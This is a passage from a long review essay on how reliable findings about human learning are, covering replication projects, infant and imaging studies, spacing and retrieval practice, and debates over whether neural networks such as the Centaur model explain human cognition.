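SCORE also measured how much a finding depends on who analyses the data. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five independent analysts reanalysed the original data for each of 100 studies. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 74% of these analyses led to the original conclusion, but only 34% gave an effect of nearly the same size. Outsiders often cannot check an analysis, since the data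 were available for only 24% of another 600 papers.

Those papers are now at least eight years old, and many journals have since tightened their rules, but they still need to improve. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes attempts to recalculate the results of 64 articles that a leading journal published in 2024 and 2025. Teams could fully reproduce 58% of them from the authors' final dataset, and 28% from the raw data, before anyone had cleaned it or excluded participants.

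### Is research on memory and learning more reliable?

Memory researchers sometimes argue that the worst replication failures come from social psychology and should not count against their own field. The Open Science Collaboration's results partly support this argument.

| Journal and topic | Replicated | Average original *r* | Average replication *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning, Memory, and Cognition* | 13 of 27 (48%) | 0.47 | 0.27 |
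| *Psychological Science*, cognitive studies | 8 of 15 (53%) | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| *Psychological Science*, social studies | 7 of 24 (29%) | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| *Personality and Social Psychology* | 7 of 31 (23%) | 0.29 | 0.07 |

Findings in cognitive psychology, which covers memory, attention and reasoning, held up about twice as often as those in social psychology. Effects shrank by roughly the same amount in both fields, between 0.18 and 0.24, so the cognitive findings survived more often largely because they had started out larger. Cognitive psychologists also often test each participant under every condition. If the same person learns one list of words with music and another without it, her two scores can be compared directly. Differences between good and bad memorisers then don't obscure the effect, and a small sample can have high statistical power.

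Still, a 48% success rate in a journal devoted to learning and memory is too low to justify trusting everything in it. The evidence is much stronger for the field's best-known effects. In *Participant Nonnaiveté and the Reproducibility of Cognitive Psychology*, Zwaan, Pecher and colleagues (2018) repeated nine classic experiments online, including one on spaced study and one on false memories. All nine effects appeared again, even in people who had already taken part in the same experiment. A finding about memory that hundreds of laboratories have used for decades is therefore probably safe, but a newly published one may have little better than an even chance of replicating.

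People can often predict which findings will replicate. As part of SCORE, two groups of human forecasters tried this, and their best methods were right 76% and 78% of the time. It is sensible for a reader to distrust a surprising result from a single small study.

### Studies of infants

Many claims about what human learners start out with rest on experiments with infants, who have had little time to learn anything. Infants cannot follow instructions or answer questions, so researchers usually measure how long they look at something. Infants are also hard to recruit, and a classic study may have tested only 16. ManyBabies, a consortium founded in 2015, repeats such studies across many laboratories.

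Its first project tested whether infants prefer infant-directed speech, the high-pitched, melodic way adults in most cultures talk to babies. This preference might help infants learn language by drawing their attention to speech. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference appeared on average across 67 laboratories, though a few saw the opposite. The consortium's original report put the effect at 0.35 standard deviations, which is modest. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. *Evidence for Infant-directed Speech Preference Is Consistent Across Large-scale, Multi-site Replication* (Zettersten, Cox and colleagues, 2024) found that the replication agreed with the earlier literature.

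The result has limits. All the laboratories played recordings of North American English, and infants growing up with it showed a stronger preference than others. A follow-up study found no sign that infants with a stronger preference later developed larger vocabularies. This finding is hard to interpret because the same infant may respond quite differently on another day. Testing more infants gives a more precise average but doesn't make the measurement of any one infant more reliable.

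A famous 2007 experiment fared worse when it was repeated. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character struggling to climb a hill, another that helped it up and a third that pushed it down. When offered the helper and the hinderer, 26 of 28 infants reached for the helper, which suggested that people begin to judge others' behaviour before they can talk. In *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, Lucca and colleagues (2025) tested 1,018 infants aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months in 37 laboratories, and could use the data from 567. Of these, 49.3% preferred the helper. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so any preference under these conditions must be slight. Hamlin co-wrote an overview by the consortium behind the new study, which says it is difficult to know whether the phenomenon, the procedure or something else, such as the pandemic,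 explains the result.

The newest ManyBabies result, which bears most directly on learning, concerns a 1999 study in which Gary Marcus and colleagues played two minutes of invented syllables to seven-month-olds. Some infants heard sequences with an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti", and others heard ABA, such as "ga ti ga". The researchers then played new syllables in both patterns. In each of the first two experiments, 15 of 16 infants listened longer to the pattern they had not heard before, and in the first they listened 40% longer on average. Because the syllables were new, Marcus concluded that the infants had learned an abstract rule. He and others used this as evidence against neural networks, arguing that a common type at the time, the simple recurrent network, could not learn such a rule because it had no way to represent repetition apart from the particular sounds in its training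 data.

In *ManyBabies 3*, Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) tested the claim with 650 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories. The infants looked for almost exactly as long during trials with the old pattern as during trials with the new one, and the data are consistent with a difference of at most about 3% in either direction. Age, exposure to several languages and the method of measuring attention had no detectable effect on the result. One laboratory accidentally played its infants four minutes of syllables instead of two, and that had no detectable effect either.

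The team replaced the original study's synthesised syllables, some of which contained sounds peculiar to English, with recordings of natural speech adjusted to a constant pitch. Only 19 of the infants matched the original group in age, language and method, too few to support much of a conclusion. A pooled analysis of 91 earlier experiments on rule learning, some of which used pictures or tones, had found an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations. So infants may well learn rules of this kind in other circumstances, and older children obviously do. But people who said that networks fell short of seven-month-olds were relying on an ability that 30 laboratories tested for and did not find.

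### Brain imaging

Imaging studies have the same problems, but more severely. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of neurons slowly and indirectly. Before researchers can compare conditions, they have to correct for head movement, align brains of different shapes, smooth the images and choose a threshold for each of many thousands of points, and there are several reasonable ways to do each step.

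Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) measured how much these choices matter in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*. They scanned 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles, gave the data to 70 teams and asked each team to test the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular regions. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a significant result, and for three others only about 6% did. For the other five, 21% to 37% did, so a reader's impression of the evidence would have depended on which team wrote the paper. The teams' intermediate maps of brain activity were more alike than their conclusions, which suggests that much of the disagreement arose when they decided from the maps whether each hypothesis was supported.

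In other studies, researchers test whether differences between people's brains correlate with differences in their abilities. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, analysed scans and test scores from about 50,000 people. The typical correlation between a brain measure and a trait such as cognitive ability was about 0.01, and the largest one that replicated was 0.16. A typical imaging study at the time had about 25 participants. With so few people, chance alone will often produce a correlation of 0.3 when the true correlation is zero. A study needs about 300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.16, and about 2,200 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.06, which was near the top of the range Marek's team observed. It needs even more if the researcher tests many parts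 of the brain.

This undermines claims such as "people with a larger region X learn languages faster", unless they come from very large samples. It matters much less for experiments that scan the same people before and after they learn something, as the juggling study by Driemeyer and colleagues did, because they compare each person's brain with itself. Even so, in *Neuroscience findings often can't be replicated*, Mackenzie (2026) reports that the results of several foundational imaging studies have not held up in follow-up research.

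### Spacing and retrieval practice

The spacing effect is about as secure as any finding in psychology. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks*, reviewed more than a century of experiments. Across 254 studies with over 14,000 participants, people recalled 47% of the material after spaced study and 37% after the same amount of study in one block. In a 2008 experiment, the same group taught obscure facts to more than 1,350 people, let them review after a gap of up to three and a half months, and tested them up to a year later. The best gap was 20 to 40% of the delay between review and test when that delay was a week, and 5 to 10% when it was a year. Waiting too long to review also hurts recall, but less than reviewing at once.

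There is less evidence from classrooms, but it supports the same conclusion. Mawson and Kang (2025), in *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning*, combined studies of real courses and estimated the benefit of spacing out study at 0.54 standard deviations. An effect of that size would lift a typical student above about 70% of those who had studied in one block.

Retrieval practice, or trying to recall something instead of rereading it, has nearly as good a record. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. Those who reread it recalled more after five minutes (81% against 75%) but less after a week (42% against 56%). This helps explain why students underrate retrieval practice, since they are likely to check what they remember soon after studying, when rereading works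 better. In *Testing (Quizzing) Boosts Classroom Learning*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2021) combined 222 studies of more than 48,000 students and found an average benefit of 0.50 standard deviations.

These averages are probably too high. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) compared 15 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, with large preregistered replications of the same effects. The pooled estimates were almost three times as large as those from the replications. Pooling cannot remove the bias that arises when failures go unpublished. But the direction of the learning effects discussed here is hardly in doubt, because they have appeared with many materials, in many laboratories and in large samples, and it would take an enormous number of unpublished failures to cancel them.

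### Practice curves and learning rates

People improve quickly when they start to practise something and then more and more slowly. No one disputes this, but the exact shape of the curve has been controversial. In *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice*, Newell and Rosenbloom (1981) argued that performance follows a power law, in which every doubling of practice cuts the time a task takes by the same fraction. If the first attempt takes 10 seconds and the second takes 8, the fourth should take 6.4 and the eighth about 5.1. They found this pattern in tasks from reading inverted text to rolling cigars.

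Averaging can produce a power-law curve even when no individual follows one. Suppose two people both start 10 seconds slower than their eventual best time. One halves the gap with each session, and the other reduces it by a tenth. Each gap shrinks by a constant proportion, which is an exponential curve. Their average gap goes from 10 seconds to 7, then 5.3, then about 4.3. The proportional drop shrinks from 30% to 24% to 19%, as it would under a power law. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000), in *The Power Law Repealed*, fitted both curves to the records of individual learners and found that the exponential usually fitted better. The slowdown itself is well established, but the power law, its best-known mathematical description, may describe group averages rather than individual learners.

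In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023), Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues analysed 1.3 million attempts at exercises by about 7,000 school and university students who were using educational software for subjects such as mathematics, science and languages. On average, students began with about 65% correct and needed roughly seven attempts at each skill to reach 80%. Their starting points differed a great deal, but they improved at very similar rates, about 2.5 percentage points per attempt. At that rate, a student who starts at 75% reaches 80% in two attempts, while one who starts at 55% needs ten. Counting only the attempts would make the first student seem a much faster learner, when she had mainly started with more knowledge.

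The dataset is impressive, but the finding that students learn at similar rates calls for caution. The software broke each subject into small skills and gave immediate feedback, which may even out differences between students. The analysis counted attempts, so two students with the same rate may have spent very different amounts of time and effort. Statistical models of this kind also pull uncertain estimates for individuals towards the average, which can hide real differences. The similarity may not extend to learning from lectures, or to skills that haven't been broken into smaller ones.

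### Growth mindset and learning styles

Growth-mindset programmes teach students that they can develop their intelligence, in the hope that they will persist when work gets hard. Early studies reported large benefits. Yeager, Hanselman and colleagues (2019) report the best single test in *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement*. They randomly assigned about 12,000 students in 65 American secondary schools to an online growth-mindset course that took less than an hour or to a similar course about the brain. Among lower-achieving students, the growth-mindset course raised average grades by 0.10 points on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

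That is a tiny improvement, though perhaps worthwhile for less than an hour's work. Macnamara and Burgoyne (2023), in *Do Growth Mindset Interventions Impact Students' Academic Achievement?*, doubt even this. They combined 63 studies with almost 98,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations, which was no longer significant once they corrected for publication bias. Supporters answer that the average hides benefits for the struggling students these programmes are meant to help, but the effects now in dispute are far smaller than those that made the idea famous.

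The belief that teaching should match a student's learning style, for example by giving "visual" learners pictures and "verbal" learners words, has even less support. Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, explained that a study supporting it must show visual learners doing better with pictures and verbal learners doing better with words. Showing only that visual learners do better with pictures isn't enough, because everyone might. Pashler and colleagues found almost no studies that met this standard.

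In a newer review, *Is it really a neuromyth?*, Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024) combined 21 studies and found an average advantage of 0.31 standard deviations for teaching matched to students' learning styles. But only 26% of the measures showed the required pattern, in which each group does best under the method matched to it, and many of the studies were of poor quality. They concluded that the benefits are too small and too rare to justify the cost. People do have preferences about how they study, but there is little sign that following those preferences helps them learn.

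### Who took part

A finding that replicates may still describe only some people. *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) cites a survey of leading psychology journals, which found that 96% of study participants came from Western industrialised countries, where about 12% of the world's population lives. Many were university students. Large replication projects usually recruit from similar groups, so they can show that an effect is dependable without showing that it is universal.

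This matters for learning because schools teach people how to learn. Wagner (1978), in *Memories of Morocco*, asked boys and young men with different amounts of schooling to remember the positions of pictures. Those with more schooling were better at recalling the pictures they had seen first, which suggests that they had silently rehearsed them. Everyone remembered the last few pictures about equally well, and people forgot at similar rates whatever their schooling. Some parts of memory may therefore be much the same everywhere while others depend on habits picked up in a classroom, and researchers who study only students cannot tell which are which.

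The tasks are also narrow. Much of the evidence on spacing and retrieval concerns word lists, foreign vocabulary and short texts, often with a test on the same day. A child learning to speak, an apprentice learning carpentry and a doctor learning to recognise a rare disease all learn over years, from other people and for reasons of their own. Experiments on word lists may reveal principles that apply to all three, but researchers have tested this far less often than they have studied how people learn word lists.

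### Reliable effects with uncertain causes

The Open Science Collaboration warned against treating a successful replication as proof that the original explanation was right. If some other process produced the first result, it could produce the second as well.

Psychologists have studied the spacing effect, for example, since the 1880s and still disagree about its cause. One theory is that people pay less attention to something they have just seen, so an immediate second look is partly wasted. Another is that a person's surroundings and thoughts change with time, so a later session ties the material to a wider range of reminders. A third is that the second session prompts people to recall the first, which strengthens the memory most when recalling it takes some effort. All of these may contribute. The mice that learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart may have done so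 through yet another process, or through a simpler form of one of these.

A teacher can space out her lessons without knowing which theory of spacing is correct. Someone applying an efficiency standard doesn't need to know either, as long as they record how the practice was spaced, because the schedule alone can change how much people retain from the same number of hours.

A mechanism standard also requires knowing how people learn, and practice curves show how hard that is to establish. Newell and Rosenbloom thought that people improve by grouping familiar patterns into larger units that they can handle in one step. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposed that each attempt leaves a separate memory, and that a person responds as soon as the quickest of them comes to mind. With more memories, the quickest is likely to be faster, but each new memory helps less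 than the one before. Both theories predict a power law, but averaging the curves of people who improve exponentially also produces one. A machine whose practice curve matched the human one exactly could therefore be learning in any of these ways or in some other way.

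## Is there a theory of human learning, and can artificial networks supply one?

Psychologists have several general theories of human learning but have never agreed on one. Associative theories hold that people learn by forming and adjusting links between things they experience together. Bayesian theories hold that people weigh hypotheses against evidence, and core-knowledge theories hold that learning builds on a few inborn ways of understanding the world. Some researchers now look to artificial networks for a better theory, or at least for evidence about the existing ones.

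### How a child learns what a "dax" is

Suppose a two-year-old's aunt points at a Dalmatian and calls it a "dax". The word could mean Dalmatian, dog, animal, spots or tail. Children often settle on a sensible meaning after hearing a new word only a few times, and each theory has an explanation for this.

In an associative account, the child can learn a word without considering what it might mean. Hearing "dax" while looking at the dog strengthens links between the sound and everything she notices, including the spots, the legs and the grass. If the next dax is on a carpet, the link to the grass becomes weaker than the links to features that keep accompanying the word. Earlier learning can also change what she notices. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (2002), Linda Smith and colleagues taught a small group of 17-month-olds the names of made-up objects, where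 objects with the same name always had the same shape. After several weeks, the children began to apply other new names to objects of the same shape, which children normally do later. They also learned names for everyday objects faster outside the laboratory.

In a Bayesian account, a child learning a new word considers possible meanings and judges how well each explains the examples she has heard. Suppose one dog in ten is a Dalmatian, and she starts out thinking the word is 20 times as likely to mean "dog" as "Dalmatian". The first example is certain to be a Dalmatian if the word means "Dalmatian", but has only a one-in-ten chance of being one if the word means "dog" and the examples are dogs picked at random. Seeing one Dalmatian therefore cuts the odds in favour of "dog" from 20 to 1 down to 2 to 1. Three in a row would have a one-in-a-thousand chance if the word meant "dog", so after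 three the odds are 50 to 1 in favour of "Dalmatian". Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum (2007) found this pattern in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*. Adults and young children often extended a new word to other dogs after seeing one Dalmatian, but mostly kept it for Dalmatians after seeing three.

Core-knowledge theorists ask why the child considers so few meanings. "Dax" could mean a dog's left half, or a dog together with the grass under it. The psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey argue that infants already divide the world into solid bodies that move as a whole, and that they also start with some grasp of number, space and other people's actions. With Nancy Soja, they tested two-year-olds in *Ontological Categories Guide Young Children's Inductions of Word Meaning* (1991). The children extended a new name for a solid object to things of the same shape, and a new name for a soft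 substance to the same substance in other shapes. Even children who did not yet use the grammar that separates words like "cup" from words like "sand" made this distinction.

The change from "dog" to "Dalmatian" seems to favour the Bayesian account, because a simple associative model predicts the opposite. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, if the dog's shape and its spots each have a learning rate of 0.2, the link from the shape to the word rises from 0.2 after one Dalmatian to 0.39 after three, so the child should become more willing to call a plain brown dog a dax. If she keeps meeting brown dogs that nobody calls a dax, the link from the shape weakens, and eventually only the spots predict the word. But that takes longer than the experiment did, so an associationist has to add an assumption, such as a tendency to attend to whatever the examples have in common.

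The effect also depends on details that the Bayesian calculation leaves out. John Spencer and colleagues (2011) reported that adults no longer narrowed the meaning when they saw the examples one after another instead of side by side. In *Still Suspicious*, Molly Lewis and Michael Frank (2018) reported 12 experiments with 600 participants. They concluded that this timing does not matter, but that it matters whether people get the one-example or the three-example questions first.

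A similar dispute concerns whether children are born distinguishing solids from substances. Eliana Colunga and Linda Smith (2005), in *From the Lexicon to Expectations About Kinds*, trained artificial networks on nouns with the same statistical structure as those young children know. The networks learned to extend names for solids by shape and names for substances by material, without having the distinction built in. Two-year-olds have heard plenty of nouns, so they could have learned the distinction this way. Infants have heard fewer, but evidence about what they know is fragile, as the failure to replicate their rule learning in 30 laboratories showed.

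The theories are also partly compatible. In Marr's terms, the Bayesian calculation mainly describes the problem a word learner faces, while linking features to sounds is part of a procedure for solving it. A child could start with an inborn idea of an object, adjust associations, and end up with roughly the beliefs that follow from Bayes' rule. Bayesians and associationists still disagree about the procedure. Rothschild explains that a Bayesian model needs its own hypotheses and starting probabilities for each subject, whereas associationists claim that the same learning rule operates in all of them.

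### Rothschild's case for associationism

Rothschild argues that, because nobody has a well-developed theory of how people learn, machines that learn to use language, recognise objects and play chess are a natural provisional model of human learning. He asks what they would teach us if they were a good model, without claiming that they are. He admits that they train on far more data than any person encounters, use algorithms with no known biological counterpart, and fail in ways that people do not.

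Rothschild's main observation is that supervised learning, or learning from right answers, underlies both language models and machines that seem to have little in common with them. To build an image generator, developers add random noise to pictures and train a network to predict the noise. The network can then turn pure noise into a new picture by removing a little of it at a time. A chess program can use temporal-difference learning, in which its own later estimates serve as the right answers. He credits much of recent AI to the ingenuity of people who found ways to turn such different problems into supervised learning.

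Rothschild thinks this supports two old associationist ideas. One is that a single learning rule can produce very different abilities, as B. F. Skinner believed when he extended conditioning from animals to human language and culture. The other is that learning consists of many small corrections that reduce error. He thinks the strongest support is that a major objection has nearly collapsed. As late as 2002, the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons" why networks could not explain structured thinking or learning from one example.

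Rothschild replies to Sutton that brains may construct their own right answers, and this idea applies easily to the dax. If the child expects her aunt to say "dog" and hears "dax", the word she hears corrects her prediction without a teacher marking it. As evidence that brains learn this way, Rothschild cites the match between dopamine and reward prediction errors. But that match is weaker evidence for his view if the brain learns by working back from rewards, as the rival theory of dopamine holds.

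Rothschild calls the associationism he defends "modest" because it has limits. Networks succeed partly because of structures that no classical associationist imagined, such as the attention mechanism that lets a language model relate each word to others in the text. A shared learning rule also doesn't show that people start without inborn biases. Rothschild thinks the evidence for such biases about number, agency and space still stands, so a core-knowledge theorist can accept most of his argument.

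He also separates training from what a trained system does afterwards. Gradual correction during training produces a language model, but a model working through a problem step by step is doing something closer to reasoning than to conditioning. In the dax example, the child brings two years of experience to the word, as a language model brings its pretraining to a new prompt, and the nearest equivalent of hearing the word three times is in-context learning. Rothschild's associationism might therefore explain how the child became a fast word learner without explaining how she learned this word.

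### Does a method that works reveal how people learn?

One working network refutes the claim that no network could do a task, but it is much weaker evidence that people do the task in the same way. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, a program that accurately predicts a protein's final shape from its chemical sequence but does not model the physical process of folding. AlphaFold's success therefore doesn't show that proteins fold by the same process the program uses to predict their shape.

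Rothschild's evidence that one learning rule works everywhere also has another explanation. Engineers reuse methods that work, and their chips already suit backpropagation, so they would probably use it for images, chess and language even if other rules could also learn all three. Evolution worked with different materials and under different pressures. If several kinds of learner could acquire language, the success of one gives us no reason to think humans are that kind rather than another.

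The argument would be stronger if associationism predicted something its rivals did not, such as the order in which children master words, the mistakes they make, or a signal in the brain. Rothschild agrees that evidence from psychology and neuroscience has to settle whether AI systems are good models. Researchers have tried to provide such evidence by comparing networks with recorded brain activity and with people's choices.

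### When networks predict neurons

To compare a network with a brain, researchers usually show the same pictures to both. They fit a weighted combination of the network's units to each neuron's responses, then test how well it predicts the responses to new pictures. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) reports that good models explain about 50% of the variation in responses in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a region that helps to recognise objects. Scores like this are the main reason people call such networks brain-like.

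Muzellec and Kar also ran the test in the other direction, using neurons to predict the network's units. The two directions can give very different results. Suppose a monkey's neurons represent only an object's shape and size, while a network represents shape, size and background texture. The network would get a perfect score for predicting the neurons, but the neurons could not predict the units that respond to texture.

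In a study whose final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, networks that predicted neurons well often contained many units that the neurons could not predict. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and planes, against various backgrounds, and another 300 that showed the objects as outlines, drawings or art.

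Electrodes reach only a small sample of a monkey's neurons, while researchers can record every unit in a network. This difference probably doesn't fully explain the asymmetry, because the team could predict one monkey's neurons from another's equally well in both directions. Monkeys may still represent some of the missing features in other parts of the brain.

In a related conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) found that the units that neurons could predict were also better than other units at predicting how accurately people and monkeys told objects apart. A network can therefore score highly because part of it resembles a brain, while relying partly on features that a brain may not use. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) also recommends mapping in both directions, from network to brain and from brain to network, as one would to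 compare two animals. Resemblance can also depend on what the animal is doing. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with neurons in two monkeys and found a poorer match when the monkeys had to identify objects than when they only looked at them.

These comparisons concern what a trained network and an experienced monkey represent, and give little evidence of how either learned it. In a study of learning itself, published in July 2026, Lynn Sörensen, James DiCarlo and Kohitij Kar trained animals and a network to identify the same objects. As the network improved, it reorganised itself in ways that closely paralleled the changes in the animals' brains, according to MIT's *How visual learning happens in the brain*. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* explains that the researchers first matched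 their networks to the neurons of untrained monkeys, so that they could compare the changes on the same scale.

This is better evidence for Rothschild's position than a match between finished systems. It suggests that training changes a monkey's visual system roughly as one would expect if the changes served to improve performance. As with the recordings from the prefrontal cortex, however, the match does not identify the learning rule. In a paper from Meta, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues searched the human brain for signs of backpropagation's corrections. The order and location of the signs they found did not fit the brain's hierarchy. They concluded that networks and brains may represent similar things but probably learn to do so by fundamentally different mechanisms.

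### Centaur and its critics

Other researchers have tried to model people's behaviour directly. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta that anyone can download. They trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments rewritten as text, with more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. Many of the experiments involve learning, for example from the payouts of imaginary slot machines. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next choice from the experiment's instructions and everything the participant has done so far.

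The team held back data from a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average score corresponds to giving a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Namazova and colleagues point out that the comparison puts the specialised models at a disadvantage, because researchers normally fit them to each participant separately.

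Centaur also predicted behavior well in experiments outside its training data. For instance, it was trained on a task about spaceships searching for treasure and could predict choices in a version about magic carpets. It predicted answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although Binz's team had left all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data. Its uncertainty about a choice also helped predict how long people took to make it.

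Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating her behavior over a whole experiment. In one task that Namazova and colleagues used, option 1 gives a reward 80% of the time and option 2 gives one 20% of the time, until the probabilities swap without warning after 50 trials. A model that predicts that a person will repeat her last choice will usually be right, because people mostly do. But when the same model makes its own choices, it will tend to stay with option 1 long after the swap.

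Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur by feeding its own choices back to it. It adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Llama adapted better, although its predictions were worse. This comparison used simulated choices from a simple learning model instead of human data, so it shows that a model can predict choices well and still behave very differently when it makes its own, but it doesn't show how far Centaur is from real people. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do, often because it kept applying a rule that had changed.

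The two teams reached different conclusions about a third task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as many points as people and explored about as much. Namazova's team measured how often Centaur chose the better option on each trial and found that it did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left. Centaur may therefore match summary measures of people's behaviour without matching how that behaviour changes from trial to trial, which is the part that reflects learning.

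In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur uses the task instructions. They chose four of the tasks it predicted best and replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". A model that followed the order would have predicted human choices badly, but Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on all four tasks. On two of them, it did so even when they removed everything except the list of past choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers.

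That conclusion goes a little too far. Centaur's predictions were significantly worse without the original text, so it must use some of the information in that text. Its training also rewarded it for predicting people's choices rather than following instructions. But the result shows that good predictions are poor evidence that a model understands a task as participants do, since a model can predict better than psychologists' models from past choices alone.

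Other critics think that better predictions would not help. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that a theory of the mind has to rule some behaviour out. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall over time, but if someone trained Centaur on invented data showing this pattern, it would probably learn to predict it. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) adds that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly when researchers make simple changes to an experiment. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur's creators assume, without defending it, that a system which behaves like a person must think like one.

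Binz and colleagues described turning Centaur into a finished theory as the next step, and showed how Centaur might help develop one. In a task where people chose between two products using expert ratings, the researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simpler model did not. They used these mistakes to improve the simpler model, which then fit the data as well as Centaur while remaining easy to understand.

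Centaur's creators had not responded to Live Science's questions when it covered Liu and Ding's criticism in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but three of them have since helped to write the nearest thing to a reply, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. In it, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) accept that Centaur differs from people but argue that it can still help researchers to discover theories. They had language models propose theories of how people choose between products, design experiments to separate them, and revise whichever theory did worse, with Centaur in place of human participants. After 25 rounds, they tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people. The theories' predictions of how often people chose each product were typically off by about 14 and 18 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 for the two starting theories and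 13 for theories that the same procedure had found using human participants.

This is a success, since the theories could easily have described Centaur but not people. However, both starting theories ignored how much better one product's rating was than the other's, so they were easy to beat. Jagadish and colleagues also explain that the task suited Centaur because it resembled one in the training data, gave no feedback and consisted of unrelated choices. For the same reasons, it involved almost no learning. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether Centaur can help anyone discover how people learn.

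### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes neuroscience as a field that once mainly sought causes but is increasingly concerned with prediction. The dispute over Centaur is partly about whether prediction counts as understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording examined what would count as understanding. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, which engineers already understand completely. If the methods work, they should reveal how the chip processes information.

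Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and studied 3,510 of its transistors. They treated each game as a behaviour. To imitate studies of brain damage, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected some games but not others. Each transistor helps with a small operation, such as part of an addition, that one game needs at that moment and another does not. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might instead conclude that the chip has transistors specifically for *Donkey Kong*.

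They also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen, much as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a particular sight. They found some, but these have no special role in brightness. Other analyses found real features of the chip, including the regular signal that keeps its operations in step. None of the analyses showed how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

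Some of the methods may work better on brains than on chips. A brain can lose individual neurons with little effect, while losing one transistor can crash a processor. Neuroscientists can also vary an animal's task much more carefully than Jonas and Kording varied their games. But Jonas and Kording had advantages that no neuroscientist has, including a complete wiring diagram and a perfect record of every transistor's activity. Their difficulty was therefore a lack of ideas about what kind of procedure to look for, rather than a lack of data. The chip's engineers have those ideas because they designed it.

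An artificial network that learned like a child would also need explaining. Suppose a network learned the made-up word "dax" after three examples, made the same mistakes as a two-year-old, and had activity that could be predicted from her brain activity and vice versa. Psychologists would still have to work out how it learned the word. The network would be an excellent subject for experiments, because they could inspect every weight and retrain it with different experiences, which they cannot do with a child.

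## How much experience does a person need compared with a machine?

A five-year-old who can hold a conversation has heard at most tens of millions of words, while developers train leading language models on tens of trillions. This comparison is the most common evidence that machines learn inefficiently. The gap is undisputed, but its size depends on which child and which model one compares, and even more on what counts as experience.

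### How many words children hear

Researchers estimate how many words a child hears by recording samples and extrapolating. The psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, used such samples to set rough limits. In a talkative household, a child hears about a million words a month, which comes to 60 million by the age of five and more than 200 million by twenty. Someone who also reads two or three books a week could reach 400 million. Where people speak less around the child, the figure is nearer 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by the age of five. Frank points out that a child who has heard much less can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

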